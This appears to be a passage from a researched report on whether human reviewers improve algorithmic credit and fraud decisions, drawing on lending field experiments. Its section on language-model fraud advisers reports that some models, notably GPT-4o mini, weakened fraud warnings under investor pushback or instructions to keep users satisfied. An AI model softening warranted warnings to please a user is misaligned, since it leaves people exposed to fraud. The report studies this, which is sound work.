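The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Lu told ASU News that the improvement came from a relatively small set of cases in which officers corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. To see why, suppose a model gives yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 40 recommendations, and is right about 30 of them, removes 30 errors and adds ten, which leaves 80. A more sceptical reviewer who overrides 200,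 and is right about 60, removes 60 errors but adds 140, which leaves 180.

A reviewer's overrides reduce the number of errors only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. To save money, the reviewer may need to be right far more often. If a default costs the lender ten times what a good loan earns, overriding a refusal is profitable on average only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above about 91%.

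When the algorithm's own reasons conflicted, which the researchers call self-contradiction, officers were more likely to disagree with it, and the conflict helped them do so in the right cases. For example, a model might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. Other differences between how officers and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement but did not improve the results, so an officer's sense that they would have decided differently was apparently a poor reason to override.

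Showing officers the reasons made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Lu says this reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. If officers had simply become more lenient, they would also have refused fewer good applicants, but probably approved noticeably more bad ones. A small increase in bad approvals could still have gone undetected.

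These findings seem to conflict with the loan experiment of He and colleagues, in which explanations made people give up more of their correct answers. Participants there also decided alone first, so deciding first can't be enough to protect people from bad advice. The amount of information may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues showed only 11 facts about each applicant, which left participants little to check the model's reasons against. That is closer to the limited-information condition, where showing the reasons also did harm. Experience may be another factor, since the loan officers knew the work, unlike the volunteers.

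Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a separate field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators with limited information saw 12 common items, such as income and payment history. Those with rich information saw about 60 more, including phone use, online shopping and how often the applicant visited shopping malls. People improved on the model's decisions only when they had both the rich information and the model's reasons. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates:

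| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Staff, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Staff alone, with rich information | 10.6% |
| The model alone, with rich information | 5.2% |
| Staff with rich information, the model's advice and its reasons | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the model, but people reduced the remaining defaults by about two fifths. A lower default rate can also mean that a lender became stricter and turned away more good applicants. But Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions, so strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

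Evaluators in this experiment also reduced a gender gap when they saw the model's reasons. The model treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more, and the evaluators reconsidered such cases. They sometimes connected an unfamiliar item of data with another they had overlooked, and used both to correct the model.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

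One Chinese lender has tried both full automation and human review. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers assessed small-business owners. An AI system then decided every application until mid-2023, when the company brought in experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, give two reasons for the change. A new cap on interest rates, 24% for this company, limited how far the model could raise rates to make up for risk. Competition had also pushed the company towards a wider range of customers, for whom soft information probably mattered more.

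The company's model uses conventional machine learning on more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then picks an officer at random, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the staff member who took the application. The officer makes the decision, sets the terms and must write down the reasons.

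Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the model:

| Average per loan | Model's terms | Officer's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (estimated for the model) | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so the officers often overruled it. The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions still earned the company about 9% more than the model's terms would have.

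That comparison depends on how the researchers worked out a profit that nobody could observe. Profit on the officer's terms is the present value of what the borrower paid back minus what the company lent. For the model's terms, Chen and colleagues made three assumptions:

- Borrowing would have changed in proportion to the credit limit, so half the limit would have meant half the borrowing.
- The borrower would have been just as likely to fall behind on payments.
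- Where the model recommended refusal, the company would have lent the money to other customers at the previous month's average interest rate.

The officer's contribution is then

contribution (%) = 100 × (profit on officer's terms − estimated profit on model's terms) ÷ amount borrowed.

In one example from the paper, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. On the model's terms, the customer would have borrowed 50,000 yuan and the company would have made 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed. That gain came entirely from lending more, since each yuan lent earned about 5.9% on the officer's terms and would have earned about 7.0% on the model's.

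The averages suggest the same thing. The officers' credit limits were 27% higher than the model's, but their profits were only 9% higher. Differences in loan size explain more than a third of the variation in officers' contributions, far more than differences in interest rate or term do.

Lending more is a gain if borrowers repay, and here they generally did. Borrowers fell at least ten days behind on about 16% of the loans, but the company usually recovered at least the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. A lender without such methods might lose money on the same decisions. Profit also doesn't measure the harm to a borrower who took on too much debt.

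The average contribution was also small, at 0.21 yuan per 100 yuan borrowed. Officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans, sometimes by a lot.

The data are also limited to approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about applicants it refused. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their conclusions. They understand from the company that officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the model would approve, and when both refuse, there is no difference to measure. But without data on refusals, the study can't show whether officers stop bad loans that the model recommends, which is what a bank worried about over-trust in approvals would most like to know. If officers refuse these applicants as rarely as the company thinks, they protected it from mistaken approvals mainly by lending less than the model suggested. They cut the suggested amount by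 at least 10% on a quarter of the loans.

### What made officers more or less useful

Officers contributed more when their written reasons contained soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. The table compares officers' contributions in different circumstances with their contributions on other loans.

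| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference per 100 yuan borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote an unusually long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
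| Approval came during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Approval came just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Colleague who took the application worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind on the number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
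| Borrower already had loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 |

Human judgement has its own weaknesses, and some of them outweighed the benefit of soft information. A shared home province lowered an officer's contribution by more than twice as much as any kind of soft information raised it. The company displayed approvals on a large screen so that officers could see how their colleagues were doing, and those who were behind on their targets made less profitable decisions. Remote areas were also a problem, probably because officers visited less often to check that local staff were describing applicants honestly.

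Chen and colleagues interpret the results for borrowers with other loans and for officers who asked for documents again as signs of under-trust. One officer told them, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But asking to see a bank statement may just be careful work, and borrowers with several loans may be hard for anyone to judge. These results are all correlations, and together they explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions.

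On July 1, 2024, the company began evaluating its officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months. It had not explicitly counted loan quality before. Holding people responsible for results is a large part of the case for human review, so the change is a useful, if imperfect, test.

| Circumstance | Difference per 100 yuan, January–June | Difference per 100 yuan, July–December |
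|---|---|---|
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Colleague in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind on approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had other loans | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Officers seem to have used soft information better once loan quality counted, and personal ties did much less damage. But busy hours, approval targets and apparent under-trust in the model caused larger losses than before. Officers who worried more about defaults may have relied more on their own judgement, even when the model's was better, and thinking harder may have tired them more.

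The comparison has no control group. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, which could also have made officers less lenient. The figures show only what was linked to officers' gains and losses in each half of the year, not whether the new policy made officers more valuable overall.

### Giving some lenders more discretion

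A randomized experiment can show more clearly whether discretion itself improves decisions. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports one with 428 companies that give their customers trade credit, delivering goods and letting the customer pay later. The companies all used a credit platform whose machine-learning model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. A randomly chosen half got a slider to adjust the recommendation up or down based on their expertise and private information.

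As intended, companies that had the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit from some customers to others without giving more overall. Their customers' payments and credit scores later improved more than those of the other companies' customers.

The slider improved credit risk only for private firms that had neither public financial statements nor a social media account. It made no detectable difference for public firms or for private firms with social media accounts. Public sources apparently gave the platform's model enough information about those firms that a lender's own knowledge added little. This supports the soft-information argument, but it also suggests that human discretion becomes less useful as models gain access to more data.

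Where companies competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more future orders. Costello and colleagues think these companies may have knowingly accepted more risk to gain sales. An override can therefore look like a mistake in the default figures even though it served another of the firm's goals. To judge its reviewers fairly, a bank has to decide which goals should count.

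Companies without the slider could still ignore the model, so the experiment compares two levels of human discretion rather than people with machines. The experiment was also short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

### Working harder because a score is coming

Reviewers did more work when software gave them an answer in an early experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small business loans, though elsewhere they may do less. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, randomly gave some of the bank's credit committees a computer-generated credit score when they began to discuss an application. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had gathered the information, the branch manager and one or two specialists. It could approve the application, reject it, ask for more information or refer it to a regional manager.

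Committees with a score spent longer on applications and referred half as many to the regional manager. The extra effort went mostly into cases that were hard to evaluate. This may be because the score gave them useful information, or because it made them more concerned about how they looked, since referring an easy case to the manager is embarrassing when everyone can see from the score that it is easy.

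To separate these explanations, the researchers had some committees make a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing it would appear immediately afterwards. These committees also reached more decisions than committees that got no score. About 75% of the total increase came before they saw the score, so most of the effect came from expecting it, not from the information in it.

The experiment is better evidence about effort than about accuracy, because the increase in output was in the number of cases committees settled themselves, and the default rate did not change. Still, this left the bank's senior managers with fewer cases to handle, and loan quality did not appear to suffer.

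A language model's finished credit memo might have a different effect, because it does much of the committee's work instead of just giving it a number to justify its decision against. An experiment on purchasing at a Chinese company, also summarised on Lu's research page, suggests that the effect of AI advice depends on who sees it. When buyers received an AI system's recommendations directly, they relied on them too much and made less effort, and costs eventually rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder.

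### Why customers trust a banker's advice

A human reviewer can also change how customers react to a decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They built a machine-learning model that advised on investments in personal loans, then showed its advice to the bank's advisers, who had the final say over what to recommend. The advisers changed the advice significantly without lowering its average quality.

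The researchers then gave the advice to customers visiting a branch, who had already chosen how to invest money provided for the experiment. Some customers got the model's advice, and others got advice that a banker had finalised with the model's help. For some of the second group, the researchers labelled the advice as coming from a human and did not mention the AI.

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the model's, especially for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. They followed it about equally closely whether or not they knew AI had played a part, so it is unlikely that they valued the combination of human and machine skills. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased their emotional trust in the advice, not their belief in its quality.

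A banker's name can make advice more persuasive, which helps when the advice is good and customers would otherwise ignore it. But it could also make bad advice more persuasive, including a language model's mistake that the banker failed to catch. A bank that uses human review to reassure customers therefore has to know how well its reviewers check the advice.

### From scoring models to language models

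Some of these findings are about people and probably apply whatever kind of adviser they use. A loan officer who is tired, behind on approvals or partial to someone from the same province will still have those weaknesses when a language model writes the memo.

Soft information should still help a reviewer who has direct contact with the case. The Chinese officers met every applicant, so they could learn things that weren't in the model's data. An analyst who reads only a language model's summary may have less information about the case than the model had. Language models can also use some soft information, such as notes and letters that a conventional scoring model would ignore. Chen and colleagues used BERT, a small language model, to sort thousands of officers' comments by topic. But a model can't use information that nobody has recorded, so a reviewer may add more by asking an applicant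 the right question than by interpreting the answer.

Contradictory reasons, which guided the best overrides in *The Power of Disagreement*, may be harder to spot in a language model's output. When a scoring model lists the factors behind its recommendation, any conflict between them is visible. A language model justifies its recommendation with a connected argument, which may omit a conflicting fact or explain it away. None of these field studies tested this, but the results for the language-model group in He and colleagues' experiment give some reason for concern. A reviewer who can also see the original score and records is more likely to notice a conflict that the argument hides.

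Applicants use language models too, which can make their written applications less informative. In another field experiment described on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model from 0% to 75%. When 15% to 30% had used one, qualified borrowers did better and defaults did not change, presumably because the model helped good applicants explain themselves. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators made less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and made worse decisions.

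The biggest difference between these loan officers and fraud analysts may be how much time they have for each case. The Chinese lender's officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, or about three per working day, so they could spend half an hour on each applicant. An analyst with several hundred alerts waiting can't do that, but could still phone the cardholder in the few cases where the evidence conflicts.

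## The case against relying on human review

Critics of human review accept that some loan officers have improved on a model's decisions, but they doubt that most reviewers will. Some want institutions to justify and test the whole system, including the reviewers, before anyone uses it. Others want the model to decide alone wherever it makes better decisions than people do.

Nearly all the evidence for both views comes from conventional models. The main exception is a 2026 experiment in which language models and members of the public advised investors about possible frauds.

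### What happens on average

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding software usually helped when people were better at the task, but adding people usually made the results worse when the software was better.

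Banks generally adopt scoring models because they predict better than staff do, so the discouraging part of this finding applies to them. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overrides it roughly at random overturns nine correct decisions for every mistake they fix.

The most encouraging lending experiments, such as *The Power of Disagreement*, came out after the meta-analysis. In them, well-informed loan officers who could see the model's reasons improved on a model that was better than they were, so the average result doesn't hold in every case. But most reviewers don't work under the conditions in these experiments, and critics of human review think policies should start from what usually happens.

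### A safeguard that may not work

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest case that human review gives false assurance. The paper examines 41 documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. They include laws, bills and official guidance, as well as manuals and court rulings about two disputed tools that American courts and child protection workers use. Seven of the documents call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of the seven defines the word precisely.

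Green argues that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, because policymakers assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, while the evidence suggests that they can't. The requirement can then do harm even if every reviewer works conscientiously, because without it the institution might have fixed or rejected the system.

An institution usually buys a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check the system's work. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one, especially when the method is hard to understand. Training reduces automation bias, but studies have found that some remains.

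Green also criticises the idea that reviewers should regularly disagree with the system to prove they are paying attention. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human almost always agrees. But if staff often have to overrule a system because it is unreliable, the institution should improve it or stop using it. A bank could also easily satisfy a rule about override rates with overrides that are mostly wrong.

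The second step concerns who takes the blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a crime. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers who relied on it. Austria's public employment service similarly praised its own algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

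A bank could do the same with a language model that drafts fraud reports. Its managers could cite the analyst's signature as the safeguard, while the analyst assumes managers would not have bought an unreliable system. Matschak and colleagues found signs that reviewers shift responsibility to the software. If managers also shift it to the reviewers, nobody may feel responsible for checking.

Green suggests that an institution should first decide whether to use a model for a decision at all, based on how trustworthy the model is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. Green doesn't propose removing people.

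| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is not trustworthy** | Mostly or only people, with the model where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Model is trustworthy** | Mostly or only the model | Mostly or only people, with the model where research shows a benefit |

A model counts as trustworthy here if it has passed rigorous, open tests, whether or not staff like it. If people will work with the model, the institution would have to test them together before using the system. It could begin with quick experiments on laypeople, repeat the most promising designs with its own staff, and keep monitoring overrides after launch. It would then publish its case for using the system, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

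Judging whether a payment matches a cardholder's habits probably needs little discretion, so a well-tested model could do most of that work on a fraud desk. Assessing a mortgage application from a couple on parental leave needs more discretion. Banks don't hold public votes on their software, so a board or a regulator would have to take the place of an elected body. The EU's data protection supervisor sets a similar standard, defining effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

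The evidence for the first step is strong but not entirely consistent. Green cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and several of the lending studies that favour human review appeared after Green wrote. The evidence for the second step consists of cases in which institutions used human oversight to defend weak systems. These cases do not show how often oversight leads an institution to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

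### Reviewers who can't tell good advice from bad

Green's view of reviewers draws on earlier experiments. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on predictions about loans and about releasing defendants before trial. The workers had the help of a conventional risk score.

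Green and Chen judged the results by three standards. People should predict more accurately with the score than without it. They should be able to tell how reliable the score and their own judgement are, and rely on each accordingly. They should also treat different groups fairly when they use the score.

Participants generally predicted better with the score, but they judged its accuracy and their own poorly, and they didn't rely on it more when it performed better. They usually departed from it in the wrong cases. Green also cites the work as evidence of racial bias in how people use such advice.

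Explanations of the score didn't help people use it well, but making a prediction before seeing the score improved results. The experiment therefore supports Green's demand that institutions test their reviewers, but also suggests that some forms of review would do better than others in such a test. The participants were not loan officers and could not talk to applicants.

### A European test with bankers

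The European Commission's research service tested professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy, of whom 705 worked in banking and 706 in human resources. The experiment ran in 2023 and had three stages:

1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender.
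2. The researchers trained conventional models, called random forests, to predict which applicants would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.
3. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, to hire or to lend to. About a third of them had no model. The others saw grades from either the fair or the generic model, including a grade for each characteristic.

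The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and discriminatory models about equally, so the warning made no visible difference. They didn't follow either model much. Even when a model put one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

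The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows what this cost them.

| Average result | No model | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: if they had always followed the model | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Human resources: sums solved by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
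| Human resources: if they had always followed the model | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without a model, professionals did no better than random choice, and access to a model didn't help. Bankers with the discriminatory model would have earned about 9% more by always following it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, or under-trust, rather than automation bias. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that reviewers approve whatever a machine recommends. It is better evidence that reviewers can fail to use good advice, which is also a reason not to rely on them.

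Participants still adopted some of the discriminatory model's biases. Without a model, they slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. The full report's closer analysis finds this reversal among male participants and a weaker effect among women. The discriminatory model also made people less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not stop German participants from favouring Germans.

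Although these reviewers largely ignored the model, they picked up some of its bias and gained little of its accuracy. Even a few changed decisions can shift the totals if the changes all go in the same direction.

Participants also had little idea how they were using the model. People who reported relying on it were no more likely to have followed it, and people given the discriminatory model rated it no less fair. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They believed they were better than software at judging individual circumstances, but they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

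The European Commission's EU Policy Lab reached a conclusion similar to Green's in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). It calls for a shift from relying on individual reviewers to an integrated system, with rules for overrides and regular checks on the decisions that people and models reach together.

### How far one weak design can be generalised

The professionals in the Commission's experiment had almost no information that the models lacked. They saw six facts about each applicant, and the generic model used the same six. The interview was just a grade based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The professionals couldn't question applicants or look at their bank statements. Even an excellent loan officer would have found it hard to improve on a model under those conditions. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, by contrast, the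 evaluators who improved on the model had about 70 items to work with.

The comparison may also overstate how well the models perform. The researchers trained and checked them on the same 528 people from whom the professionals later chose, without setting aside a separate group for a final test, so always following the model would probably have earned less with new applicants. How quickly someone adds up numbers, or how willing they are to return money in a game, is also only a rough proxy for how they do a job or repay a loan.

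With a language model, reviewers might have made the opposite mistake and trusted the advice too much. The models' advice in this experiment came as plus and minus signs, which are easy to disregard. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, participants agreed with the advice 89% of the time when a language-model agent explained it. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a bank can't assume that reviewers who ignored an old scoring tool will be equally independent when they read a language model's well-written explanation.

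The experiment shows that a job title and a financial incentive don't make someone an effective reviewer, which supports testing each review arrangement before use. It doesn't show that a bank's reviewers would fail such a test if they met applicants, saw more of the file and learned how their decisions turned out. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly argues that institutions should assess human control continuously, because oversight that doesn't work could leave people worse off.

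### Car loans without an underwriter

Other critics see less need to improve reviewers because they think a good model often does better without them. The strongest evidence comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a study of one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 the company introduced a system that could assess an application and set the terms of a loan without a person. It kept the human underwriters who did the same job, and randomly assigned each application to the system or an underwriter.

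About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealers led to roughly 140,000 loans. Random assignment makes the comparison much fairer than one between two lenders with different customers. Jansen and colleagues' 2021 presentation of the results gives the main differences:

| | Human underwriters | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability of loans | 26.4% | 2.7 percentage points higher |
| Default rate | About 23.5% (implied by the reported difference) | 1.6 percentage points lower |
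| Interest rate | – | 0.44 percentage points higher |

The automated system earned about 10% more profit. Part of that may have come from charging higher interest rates, so the lower default rate is better evidence that the system made good lending decisions. Higher rates also make loans harder to repay, which makes the lower default rate more impressive.

People and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On complex and risky ones, people did much worse, while the system's performance stayed fairly steady. This counts against the common plan of letting software handle easy cases and sending hard ones to people. When a case is hard because many facts interact, a model can often weigh them better than a person can, but a person has an advantage if the difficulty is an important fact missing from the file and they can find it.

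However, the underwriters made their decisions without the system's recommendation, so the experiment didn't test whether human review would improve the model's decisions or make them worse. Costello and colleagues found that lenders with more freedom to adjust a model's recommendation did better in some markets. A lender could act on both results by using the model for most decisions and asking staff to correct it where they have private information.

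### Paid to say yes

Car loans also show how incentives can distort a reviewer's judgement. When a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required a special exception and a higher interest rate. But dealers often invited several lenders to bid for the same customer, and an underwriter who wanted to win could offer a risky borrower a cheap loan just below the limit.

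Borrowers whom human underwriters approved for loans just under the limit had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. Within three years, about 21% of those loans had defaulted, compared with about 13% of the automated system's loans in the same range. The system's profit advantage there grew to 28%.

These underwriters had a reason to approve bad loans and a rule they could work around, but no model to over-trust. A reviewer with the same motives could just as easily accept a language model's favourable memo without checking it, or override an unfavourable one.

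A pay experiment at a large American bank isolates this problem more clearly. The bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) found in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* that these officers lowered their lending standards and that more of their loans defaulted.

When the bank changed the officers' contracts, it gave them a reason to use their judgement differently. Their ability presumably stayed the same, so poor decisions may be the fault of whoever designed the job. A fraud desk that rewards analysts for closing alerts has a similar problem, because accepting the model's output is quicker than phoning the cardholder. Removing the analyst would solve this, but changing the reward might too. The Chinese lender got mixed results when it began to count defaults as well as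 approvals, so any new reward would need testing.

People have trouble with recorded information even when their incentives are sound. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Miao Liu studied a small-business lender and could see all the recorded information available to its loan officers. Liu could therefore separate the part of each decision that followed from those records and the part that reflected something else, such as an impression from a conversation.

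Liu compared the officers with a machine-learning model that made much better use of the records, and found that their main weaknesses were limited attention and overreaction to salient information. An officer might fix on one dramatic fall in sales and overlook several less striking figures that matter more. A model that weighs the recorded figures could correct for this, but it can't replace the part of the decision that depends on unrecorded information. Liu's result therefore supports automating a task within the decision more than automating the whole decision.

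### Language models as fraud advisers

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and language models each advised an investor who was considering an opportunity. It covered seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini from 2024 and 2025, and 1,201 American adults, most of whom scored highly on a test of financial knowledge.

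Three of the 12 opportunities were ordinary funds, such as one that tracked the American stock market, and three were risky but legal investments. The other six were frauds or offers with impossible or implausible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. Some investors asked for an honest assessment, and others made clear that they already liked the idea. The investors then pushed back against any warning.

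| Opportunity | People who endorsed it | Language-model answers that endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary funds | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Risky but legal | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent or implausible | 13–14% | 0% |

The models' warnings were very slightly stronger for enthusiastic investors, although Powdthavee had expected the models to tell those investors what they wanted to hear. After the investor pushed back, between 16% and 26% of people dropped their warnings, depending on the type of fraud and how the conversation had begun. For the models, the share ranged from zero to about 8%. Models went from refusing to endorse an investment to endorsing it in only nine of 3,350 later answers.

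These results should surprise anyone who assumes that a person would catch a language model's mistakes about fraud. The models endorsed none of the six bad investments in their first answers, so one of these participants reviewing those answers would have had no mistaken endorsements to correct, and any endorsement the reviewer added would have been an error.

The models had weaknesses that the zero does not reflect. They declined to endorse ordinary funds more than half the time, so customers who wanted a straight answer often didn't get one. They didn't call these funds fraudulent, however, and their warnings about them were close to zero. GPT-4o mini began with strong warnings about the frauds, averaging 4.4 on a five-point scale, but weakened them by 2.3 points on average when the investor pushed back. Gemini gave weaker warnings than the other models when the signs of trouble were subtle.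 In a further test, instructions to keep the user satisfied also weakened the warnings but did not remove them.

The evidence about people has limits too. People reported on their own warnings, while GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, scored all the models' answers, including its own. When GPT-4o scored people's written answers, fewer people had dropped their warnings than their own reports indicated, although they still did so more often than the models. More than a quarter of people gave second answers that GPT-4o couldn't use because they were off topic, too short or made no assessment.

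For a bank, the most important limit is that the participants were not fraud analysts and the frauds came from regulators' textbook categories. The models had 1,680 conversations about bad investments, but these covered only six schemes. A fraudster with a new scheme will try to make it look like one of the ordinary funds. A bank can infer little from the models' record on impossible returns about how they would judge a payment that looks normal except for a slightly unusual address.

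Powdthavee's experiment also had no condition in which a person reviewed a model's advice. The results support using language models where the alternative is an untrained person, such as a friend who gives investment tips. They can't show whether a bank should remove a trained analyst who reads a model's report and can check it against the customer's account.

### Which errors remain

A model can make fewer errors than a human reviewer and still make some that the reviewer would have caught. The argument for letting the better of the two decide alone is sound if a bank has to choose one and cares only about the number of errors, but usually neither condition holds.

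Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer working alone gets 100 wrong. They make the same mistake in 20 cases.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 870 | 80 |
| **Model wrong** | 30 | 20 |

The model and the reviewer disagree in 110 cases, and the model is right in 80 of those. If the bank always sides with the model, it makes 50 errors, and if it always sides with the reviewer, it makes 100. But if the reviewer learns to override the model in only 40 of the disagreements, and is right in 25 of them, the bank makes 40 errors, fewer than either would have made alone.

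The average error rates, 5% and 10%, don't show whether this is possible. It depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap, and on whether anything identifies the cases where the reviewer is right, as contradictions in the algorithm's reasons did in *The Power of Disagreement*. A bank whose reviewers lack such a signal should probably follow the model, at least if both kinds of error cost about the same.

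Errors can also harm some groups more than others. In the Commission's experiment, the discriminatory model, which favoured men and Germans, would have earned bankers 119.8 points, compared with 114.9 for the fair model. Human reviewers didn't solve the problem of discrimination, but a bank that compared only average returns would have missed it and chosen the discriminatory model.

Some errors don't appear in averages. The car lender's records show how 140,000 loans turned out, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. (Many of the applicants who didn't borrow from this lender were probably not refused, since they could take a loan from a rival.) An automated system could have had higher profits and fewer defaults per loan even if it turned away more creditworthy people than the underwriters did.

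Past averages may also stop applying when conditions change. Khoei asks why many lenders still depend mainly on people when studies like Jansen and colleagues' make automation look attractive. One possible answer is that a model trained on ordinary years can go badly wrong in a shock such as the pandemic, when people who had always paid on time suddenly lost their incomes. An underwriter who reads the news might notice the change sooner, though underwriters can also panic. A model that decides alone will apply the same outdated pattern to every applicant until someone changes it.

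## The case for conservative thresholds

A bank can also let a model approve or refuse cases automatically only when the evidence is strong, and have people decide the uncertain ones. The traffic-light system at German lenders works roughly like this.

The approach appeals to people on both sides of the argument about human review because it seems to avoid the question of whether people or models are better overall. But the best thresholds depend heavily on how well reviewers do their job, so a bank still has to find that out.

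### Which mistake to be cautious about

A "conservative" threshold can mean one that flags more cases or one that flags fewer. A lender worried about losses might refuse everyone with an estimated default risk above 10% instead of 20%, which guards against false negatives but turns away more people who would have repaid. A bank worried about harming customers might block payments only when the estimated chance of fraud is above 60% instead of 30%. This reduces false positives, but more fraud gets through unless someone reviews the payments between the two thresholds.

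In discussions of over-trust, a conservative threshold usually means that software acts against a customer on its own only when the evidence is very strong. A bank with a single threshold can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Adding a second threshold, with human review of the cases in between, lets the bank be cautious about both, but it then has to pay its reviewers and accept their mistakes.

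### The threshold without a reviewer

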